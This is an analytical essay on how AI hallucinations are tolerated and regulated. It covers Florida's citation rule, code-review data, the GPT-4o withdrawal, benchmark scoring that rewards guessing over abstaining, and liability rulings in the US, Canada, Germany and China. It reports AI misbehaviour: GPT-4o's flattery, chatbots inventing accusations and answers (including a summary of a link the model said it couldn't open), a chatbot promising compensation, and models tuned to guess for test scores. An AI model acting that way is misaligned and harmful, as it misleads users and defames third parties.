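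Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida vouches that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", under a rule adopted in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026). The rule replaced differing local orders and stopped lower courts from requiring people to disclose AI use. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) thought it bordered on absurd to write down something so obvious. The complaint is fair, and it is also a sign of how little the standard has changed, since lawyers already had to cite real cases before ChatGPT.

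These rules all put the duty on the person who signs. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes a federal appeals court, which said in April 2026 that the duty to verify citations applies "no matter the tools attorneys use". Judges had little choice, since they can discipline the people who appear before them but not a chatbot's maker, whom somebody would have to sue separately.

The result is much like the arrangement in the imaginary planning office. Courts accept almost no invented cases in filings, but they tolerate errors in the tools and leave users to deal with them.

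Penalties on users can still put some pressure on toolmakers. A firm that has paid $59,500 has good reason to buy a safer product, just as shops bought chip readers once they had to cover fraud losses. In 2023 the legal publisher LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Research published in 2025 found that leading legal AI tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin compared legal vendors' old and new marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. Backtracking was more honest than repeating the claim, but it left buyers with no promise to enforce.

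Toolmakers could remove the most obvious errors themselves. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 check them with access to legal databases and the web. It caught all of the non-existent cases and 84 percent of the real cases that didn't support the point they were cited for, but only 18 percent of the wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Liu and colleagues want AI companies to build such checks into their free products.

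That matters most for people without lawyers, who account for about 60 percent of the American cases on Charlotin's list, according to UNC Law Library. Many of them can't pay for a legal database, so a fine gives them a reason to check but no good way to do it. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free checking tools, but these help only people who know they need them.

Little of this looks hard to undo. The two main legal databases now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented cases, and one of them, Westlaw, has added a heading for AI use to its century-old index of legal topics. If lawyers stopped citing invented cases, the heading would gather fewer entries. A duty to cite real cases would take almost no effort to meet with a reliable tool, so nobody would need to repeal it, and it wouldn't stop a legislature from also imposing a duty on toolmakers.

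### How software teams check AI-written code

Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a set of changes that a colleague reads before it is added to the shared code. Teams did this long before AI, and the process leaves good records.

Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). On teams that used AI heavily, developers merged 98 percent more pull requests, and reviews took 91 percent longer. Each developer finished 21 percent more tasks and produced 9 percent more bugs. If those figures describe the same work, bugs per finished task fell by about 10 percent (1.09 / 1.21 = 0.90), so the rise in total bugs doesn't necessarily mean worse code. These are correlations, though, and some bugs take a long time to surface.

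CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 320 pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people alone. In December 2025 it reported an average of 10.8 problems per AI pull request and 6.5 per human one. The company used its own product to count the problems. They were found in review, when the team could still fix them, so the figures don't measure faults that reached users.

It is harder to establish how much AI-written code gets a proper check. In a survey published by the code-quality company Sonar in January 2026, developers estimated that AI had written or helped to write 42 percent of the code they committed (saved to the project's history). Only 48 percent said they always checked such code first. This doesn't mean that half of it goes unread, since the other developers may check most of it and a colleague may read it afterwards. But developers who already say they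 distrust these tools evidently commit some of the output without checking it first.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed usage logs from Claude Code, its coding agent. It reported that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among people who had used it about 750 times. This looks like the drift that Rehberger worried about. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. They seem to have replaced routine approvals, which are easy to click through, with watching the agent and stepping in. Cautious people may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which could explain the higher figure among experienced users even if experience changed no one's behaviour.

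In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, so they were not simply tolerating whatever it produced. METR's follow-up found signs of dependence: 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Such dependence could make the tool hard to ban, but it is different from accepting the tool's mistakes.

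### Which coding routines would last

Some routines around coding agents would disappear without anyone deciding to end them if the agents became more reliable. One is running an agent several times and keeping the version that passes the tests. If each attempt independently succeeds 60 percent of the time, at least one of three attempts will succeed 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³). Once a single attempt succeeds 95 percent of the time, two more can add at most five percentage points, and a developer who pays for each run will soon stop running extras. Teams could drop their files of standing instructions, which list mistakes the agent must not repeat, almost as easily. Deleting a line takes seconds, although a team may keep some useless ones because nobody remembers which still matter.

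Commitments to outsiders last longer. A company may have promised its customers or auditors that a second person approves every change. If agents became so reliable that this approval caught nothing, the company would still need to renegotiate the promise before dropping it. The promise would then be preserving a wasteful check rather than a low standard.

Code that nobody on the team has read closely is probably the hardest thing to reverse. A new rule that somebody must understand every part of a payment system would be easy to adopt for a team starting today, but a team with three years of unread code would have to go back through all of it. That work grows as unread code accumulates, and lock-in requires this kind of growing difficulty. Better models could reduce the work by explaining and repairing the old code. It is unclear which effect is larger, and a team that had stopped training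 junior programmers would have fewer people able to judge.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's model GPT-4o is close to a direct test of whether users can stop a company from removing a flaw. Critics said the model flattered people, which is a reliability problem because a flatterer agrees with things that aren't true. An update on 25 April 2025 made the flattery so much worse that OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had thought the update felt slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because users who tried it seemed to like it.

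On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying it wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a single system. It also reported that flattering replies fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent with GPT-5 in a test designed to provoke them. Many users were furious, some because they had come to see GPT-4o as a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and they had it within a week.

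OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and did so on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. It also said it had used the protesters' feedback to make newer models warmer and their personalities more adjustable. People protested again, but this time the company didn't reverse its decision.

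The 0.1 percent figure understates the remaining attachment to GPT-4o. It equals 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and only subscribers could choose the model. If one user in 20 paid, about 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o were still doing so every day. They also had to select it over a newer default, and some people who preferred it may never have done so.

Even so, 2 percent is a small minority, and most of the others had moved within six months. Users' attachment delayed the removal by about half a year but didn't prevent it. That delay was much shorter than the 19 years geneticists waited for an off switch in Excel. OpenAI could make the change centrally and had its own replacement ready for upset users.

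The test is imperfect because OpenAI removed a whole model, not just its flattery. Someone who missed GPT-4o may have missed its prose style, or a long-running story they were writing with it. OpenAI responded to the first protest partly by making GPT-5 friendlier, and said its internal tests found no increase in flattery. If those tests were right, the company kept what people liked and dropped the flaw, but users would have had little means of telling whether some of the flattery had returned with the friendliness.

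People in all three settings adapted to AI errors within months or a few years, and courts adapted by becoming stricter. These records can't show whether such adaptation prevents higher standards later, because hardly anyone tried to impose higher standards on a toolmaker. Courts regulated the people who sign filings, and software companies regulated their own staff. OpenAI removed a flawed product on its second attempt, but that was its own decision. A harder test would be a company that resisted an outside demand for reliability and cited its existing users as the reason.

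## How AI models are tested, and whether the tests reward guessing

AI developers already compete on outside benchmarks, which buyers and journalists use to compare new models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer therefore gets the same score as *abstention*, in which a model says that it does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps to explain why models still make things up.

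If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is 10 percent sure of someone's birthday can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. Guessing is the best policy whenever the model has some chance of being right. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests will tend to end up with one that guesses.

The errors begin in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, and if it appears only once in the training text, the model has little to learn it from. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases but often doesn't, and the researchers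 blame the tests.

Invented references, like those in the planning office's drafts, fit the first part of this theory less well, because authors and publishers repeat a book's details in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version in Nature, suggests that a neural network may just be worse than a database at storing titles.

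### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with some invented facts could earn 5 or 6.

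A model can score higher on accuracy than another while giving far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8 percent and o4-mini 20.2 percent, so GPT-5-mini's lower original score came from abstaining rather than from being less able to answer the questions.

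### A penalty tied to a threshold

Some exams, such as India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and older versions of the American SAT, have taken points off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want AI tests to do the same and to state the penalty in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold, t, and tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

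The penalty follows from the threshold. If a model has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L, it can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × L

by answering. The tester wants this to equal 0, the score for abstaining, when p is exactly t. Solving t − (1 − t) × L = 0 gives L = t/(1 − t), and answering then pays only when p is above t.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) If a model is 60 percent sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring, its expected score is 0.6, so it should answer. A model that is 90 percent sure should answer under both systems, since its expected score even with the penalty is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

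No single threshold suits every use, because a wrong guess about an acronym rarely matters but one about how many people a lift can carry might kill someone. Stating the threshold lets testers run the same model at several levels of caution.

### Why the old scoring persists

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, traces the mathematical rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The Nature paper's experiment suggests that a developer who stopped following the old scoring while others continued would be at a significant disadvantage, so habit alone probably doesn't explain why developers still follow it.

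To reduce errors in the experiment, a model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they differed. The wrong-answer figures in the table come from subtracting the published scores.

| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
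| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the check, all four models made fewer errors but also lost accuracy. If Grok 4's developer alone had adopted it, Grok 4 would have dropped from joint second to last, despite cutting its wrong answers by two-thirds. When the question stated how the test would score errors, a version of the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

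As in the earlier game between two consultancies, each developer's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. As long as leaderboards rank models by accuracy, a developer does better by letting its model guess, so path dependence doesn't explain that choice.

The people who run the tests keep the old scoring partly because readers want to compare new scores with past ones. Every published result adds to the stock of comparisons, which is a modest case of increasing returns. Ravikumar considers the loss of comparability a real drawback of reform, but thinks that publishing both kinds of score for a while would deal with it. For some tests this would take little extra work. Ravikumar rescored eight models on SimpleQA from published results, without running any of them again.

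Agreeing on the penalty may be harder. In Ravikumar's figures, OpenAI's o1-preview comes first if a wrong answer loses 1 point but fifth if it loses 2. At the higher penalty, Claude 3 Sonnet comes first, although it answered only 5.7 percent of the questions correctly. Developers would have reason to argue for whichever penalty favoured their model. A program that never answered would have beaten all eight models at both penalties, a result of little use to anyone choosing a model.

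Testers also have a good reason to be cautious about penalising wrong answers, because answer keys contain mistakes. Ravikumar cites an estimate that 6.49 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, have errors. If the key marked the right answer wrong on every one of those questions, a model that knew everything would score about 93.5 percent under ordinary scoring and 74 percent with a penalty of 3 for each answer marked wrong.

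These obstacles make the old scoring hard to change, but they don't amount to strong lock-in. The main difficulty is agreeing on a new rule, and one well-known tester can change its scoring without waiting for the others.

### A test that subtracts wrong answers

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Only three of the first 36 models tested scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

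By early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The new version of the test omits questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference between the two scores.

Most of the gain seems to come from models knowing more. Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. If a model answers 60 questions correctly and 30 wrongly and abstains on 10, its hallucination rate is 30/40, or 75 percent. Fable 5.2 got 79 percent right, and its score of 67 implies that it got about 12 percent wrong, so it answered wrongly on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of about half on the original, easier set.

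OpenAI's models show the same pattern. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39 percent of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 at 57 percent correct, and its hallucination rate was 86 percent according to the blog Live in the Future. On those figures, wrong answers fell from about 49 to 37 in every 100 questions, but GPT-5.5 was no more likely than GPT-5 to abstain on questions it couldn't answer correctly.

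These rates are much higher than most users would see, because the test is deliberately difficult and models must answer from memory, without searching the web. Invented answers were much rarer in the Signal65 test, where the models had documents to work from.

Some newer models do abstain. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have hallucination rates of 4 percent, the lowest on the December list. A low rate proves little by itself, because a program that never answered would have a rate of zero. In June the lowest rate, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

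Models can also abstain too much. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a test with both answerable and unanswerable questions, the small model Qwen3-8B abstained whenever it should have, but also declined 36 percent of the questions it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B did better, which suggests that a model can become more cautious without becoming useless. It abstained on 92 percent of the questions where it should have, and declined fewer than 6 percent of those it should have answered.

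Developers have only partly changed what they report when they launch a model. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 included a score that deducts points for wrong answers. Google's launch of Gemini 3 featured plain accuracy on SimpleQA, although the test's designers had not intended accuracy to be the main result. Two launches are too few to represent the whole industry, but Anthropic's shows that a developer can publish a score that penalizes wrong answers without waiting for an agreement among developers.

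Tests of longer work have also begun to penalise models for making things up. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey in which a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. An agent is therefore better off leaving out a doubtful citation than inventing one, because it can still earn credit for the rest of the document.

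### Doubts about the explanation

Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. The later experiment shows that a fix for hallucinations can lower a model's accuracy score, but not that any developer rejected a fix for that reason. OpenAI also acknowledges in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that tests don't directly cause hallucinations.

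Ravikumar considers a more damaging objection, which is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all trained models to abstain more without the benchmark reforms Ravikumar proposes. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy. Ravikumar replies that such training has only reduced the problem, and cites a study in which training models to reason made them 24 percent worse at abstaining on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence that better tests are necessary rather than just helpful.

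There is also a dispute about what the theory of pretraining counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 defines a fact as anything in the body of documents the training text comes from. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia. This criticism applies less to the later papers, which define errors separately from the training text, and it doesn't affect the calculation of when guessing raises a test score.

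Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely tell a model how sure it should be. A model could sensibly decline to answer when a test states the penalty for wrong answers, yet still guess when a planner types an ordinary request. Even if the leaderboards changed, some buyers would still prefer reports without gaps.

### Measuring reliability apart from ability

A model that abstains sensibly may still do the same job well one day and badly the next. A Princeton team that includes Narayanan and Kapoor has tried to measure reliability separately from how many tasks an agent can do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changes such as a reworded instruction, predictability of failures, and safety, by which the team means limited damage when something goes wrong.

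They measure consistency of results by running each task five times and calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks and each succeeds in 80 percent of runs. One always completes eight of the tasks and always fails the other two, so it scores 1. The other succeeds four times out of five on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The planning office could give the two tasks the first agent fails to a person, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

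Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on 26 customer-service tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But they were only slightly more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

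A model's confidence can match its success rate without helping users find its errors. For example, if a model reports 80 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 percent of them, its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. On GAIA, the newer models were no better than older ones at separating their successes from their failures, and some of the most recent were worse.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may not fit the pattern. An agent that succeeded at everything would also be perfectly consistent, so ability and consistency must eventually converge, but the difference between them still matters a great deal for an agent that succeeds 80 or 90 percent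 of the time.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), by other researchers, extends these measures to cover whether agents that keep memories or act on outside systems can recover from a failure, and whether people can control them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores before letting an agent work unattended. A large buyer could do this without any change to the public leaderboards. It would only need to run a sample of its own tasks several times each.

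## Court rulings and legislation on AI errors

When courts fine lawyers for citing cases invented by AI, they punish the users. Other judges have had to decide whether the companies that make AI products or offer them to customers are liable for the errors. Two ordinary legal tests consider what people already do and expect, so once everyone is used to a fault, there could be no legal duty to fix it.

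### How a low standard can become a legal one

The standard of care in negligence depends partly on trade practice. If every vendor sold a tool that made up one in 20 of its references, each vendor could point to the others and argue that no careful company does better.

American law has limited this argument since a 1932 ruling about two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*. In 1928 the tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the forecasts that sent other tugs to shelter. Hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

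In another barge case in 1947, Hand turned the idea into a formula. Skipping a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a vendor could spend one cent to check each answer that accuses a named person of a crime. If one such answer in 10,000 is false and does $5,000 of damage, the expected loss is 50 cents an answer, so the vendor should pay for the check even if no rival does. If the damage is only $50, the expected loss is half a cent and the vendor can skip the check.

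Industry custom protects a company only until someone proves that an affordable precaution was available. Proving this usually takes an expert and access to the company's records, which is expensive for a person with a small loss.

Product liability doesn't depend on how careful the maker was, but low expectations can weaken it too. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, which many American states have used since the 1960s, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. A kitchen knife isn't defective for being sharp, because buyers expect it to be. If ordinary users come to expect chatbots to make things up, doing so may no longer count as a defect under this test. Many states also, or instead, use a test of whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. That test is close to Hand's formula and doesn't weaken as people get used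 to a fault.

American courts haven't resolved whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of Character Technologies' chatbot app, which a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before his suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Expectations and trade practice both helped OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes how the journalist Frederick Riehl, while researching a lawsuit by a gun-rights group, pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary anyway, which said the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters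 of embezzling the group's money. The real lawsuit made no such accusation. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and Walters sued OpenAI.

On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three separate reasons.

The first was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate answers, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. As AEI recounts, ChatGPT had also displayed a warning that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. The court relied on all of this together, so the ruling leaves open whether general small print would be enough if the reader knew nothing about the subject and believed the answer.

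The second reason was that Walters hadn't shown negligence. His lawyer argued that a prudent person wouldn't release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to the ABA Journal. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he didn't contest testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or likely to be false, which is harder to prove than negligence.

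The third was that Walters had suffered no damage, which he admitted under questioning. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the suit was hopeless and that little can therefore be learned from the ruling. But in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on his blog, he points out a problem with giving companies credit for following industry practice: "as the big dog, OpenAI essentially sets its own industry standard". OpenAI would nearly always meet that standard, while smaller companies could fall short of it.

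A weakness of relying on industry custom is that it puts no pressure on the leading company to improve. Suppose the leader's tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, its rivals' tools are wrong 10 percent of the time, and a cheap check would cut either rate to 1 percent. The leader would compare well with its rivals even without the check. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a plaintiff can point to the check instead, but has to present evidence of it, and Walters presented none. The court gave OpenAI credit for doing better than its competitors without determining how much better it could have done.

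### Companies that had to answer for an AI system

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for an error by its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that customers could pay full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

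The airline used the chatbot to deal with its own customers, so the tribunal could treat the chatbot's answer like any other information on the airline's website. The case is harder when a company answers questions about third parties.

On 28 May 2026, a court in Munich ruled on a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries written by a language model that often appear above the links in Google's search results. The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes searches in January for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overviews linked two related publishers to subscription traps and bogus invoices, apparently by mixing them up with other firms. When the publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February, Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form. A search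 eight days later still produced much the same text.

A Munich court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it was liable only once somebody had shown it an obvious violation, which is how German courts treat ordinary search results. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the overviews use their own wording, those in this case contained claims found in no source, and victims would otherwise have nobody to sue.

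Google also argued that users know AI answers are unreliable and can follow the links to check, as the planning office's junior does. The court answered that Google remained responsible even though users could do further research, and observed that Google was calling its own feature largely untrustworthy (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The court also thought Google could have compared the overview with the websites underneath it, which is the kind of available precaution Hand meant when he wrote about radios.

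The ruling is narrower than some of the reaction to it suggested. The court issued an interim order barring Google from repeating a list of specific claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages and refused two of the bans each publisher requested. Google said in June that it would appeal.

Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) warns that no AI company can guarantee correct answers, so some might leave countries that follow the Munich ruling. Judge Cason had a similar worry about strict liability. This objection is stronger against damages for every error than against an order not to repeat known ones. Google told the Munich court that the disputed text no longer appeared, and later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company, so Google evidently could correct this error. Preventing a model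 from ever making the same claim in different words would be harder.

The court also relied on the overview's appearance. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that it read as a complete answer with no visible warning. Google had labelled it as AI and put further explanation behind a small menu icon. A company could respond by making its answers more accurate or by adding a prominent warning, which is much cheaper. It is unclear whether a warning would work, since the court's other reasons apply with or without one.

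### Disagreement among the German courts

Vetrugno sees German law converging on the Munich court's position. A Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle in September 2025, and a Hamburg court applied the law of personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication the same month. In May 2026, a court in Hamm reached a similar result under competition law. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationwide.

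A Berlin ruling of 1 June 2026 complicates this account. A trademark owner argued that a search operator was responsible for AI summaries because it controlled the algorithms and created new content with them (LG Berlin II, 2026). The court rejected the claim. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026), a law firm's comparison of the two cases, the court reasoned that users understand a summary draws on other people's websites, and that the operator merely provides the technical means.

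The rulings may conflict less than they appear to, since the Berlin court was deciding whether a summary counts as the operator's own commercial communication, and the Munich court whether a false accusation had damaged a company's reputation. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because operators held liable for every answer could suppress too much. It also thinks the most important part of the Munich ruling may be the operator's duty to check, after a complaint, whether the sources support the text. A higher court could keep that duty even if it rejected the idea that overviews are Google's own words.

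### Two cases about fault

The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over statements by its earlier chatbot, Bard. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the statements allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault and a false link to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge asks only whether the claim could succeed if the plaintiff's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Google is liable.

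Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the chatbot could review its own programming. This was generous, because the suit alleges that the chatbot makes things up. Documents exchanged before a trial may be more useful, because they could show what Google knew about such errors and what preventing them would have cost.

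China's first reported lawsuit over an AI hallucination was also decided on fault. *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (张, 2026) reports that a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university and got wrong information about its campus. The chatbot then promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and suggested going to court, so the user sued. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim. It held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, and that generative AI is a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault. The court found that the company had done enough by warning users and using accuracy measures common in the industry.

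Here trade practice helped to define the duty quite directly. The article also quotes Zhang Linghan, of China University of Political Science and Law, as saying that a platform can't escape liability just by blaming hallucination if it was careless or encouraged unreasonable trust. In another of its examples, an app told a diner in May 2026 that a restaurant table was reserved, although the app had no way to book one. When the reporter tried the app, it replied that it couldn't make bookings. The company had fixed the fault within weeks, without a judgment against it.

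| Case | Result | Did users' awareness of errors help the company? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Airline paid C$812 | No | Small-claims ruling that binds no other court |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Claim failed | Yes | Trial-court ruling that binds no other court |
| Hangzhou university case | Claim failed | Yes, through its warnings | In force; neither side appealed |
| Munich, AI Overviews | Interim ban on repeating listed claims | No | Google announced an appeal in June 2026 |
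| Berlin, AI summaries | Claim failed | Yes, because users knew the text was a summary | First-instance ruling |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Claim may proceed | Not decided | Liability undecided in the July 2026 order |

Of these rulings, only the one against Air Canada made a company pay for the harm an AI error had caused, and C$812 is too small a sum to change any company's plans. When the card networks made shops bear the cost of counterfeit fraud, a shop could lose about as much on a single television bought with a counterfeit card.

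### What insurers are doing

Insurers could put more pressure on companies than these cases do, because they can charge higher premiums for a high error rate before anyone is hurt. Some would rather not cover the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to sell business policies that exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In July, a Claims Journal headline described insurers' interest in AI exclusions as growing. These reports don't show how many policies actually exclude such losses.

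If an insurance policy excludes AI errors, the policyholder bears their cost. If the planning office couldn't insure itself against false references, it would have a stronger reason to pay for a reliable tool, though it might also just accept the risk.

Insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered cover for chatbot errors since 2025 through the company Armilla. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. The policy might pay for losses from that decline, but not simply because the original 5 percent of answers were wrong. Such a contract makes the early error rate the baseline, and it is one of the few documents in which a tolerated error rate appears as a number. The insurer can choose a stricter baseline at each renewal, so the original rate need not remain the standard.

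### The EU's accuracy duty and its delay

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, directly requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state the accuracy level in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum figure, but it ties its requirements to the intended use and the state of the art, so they should become stricter as the technology improves.

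Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. A general chatbot that helps a consultancy draft reports would normally fall into neither group.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few weeks before then. It also changed Article 111, which exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. The exemption originally covered systems on sale before 2 August 2026, but the cutoff is now the date the duties begin, so it moved with the delay.

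| | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Duties began, original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties begin, as amended | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Exempt if on the market before, original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Exempt if on the market before, as amended | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Companies therefore have 16 more months to release exempt systems under Annex III and two more years under Annex I, although the duties for Annex I were delayed by only one year.

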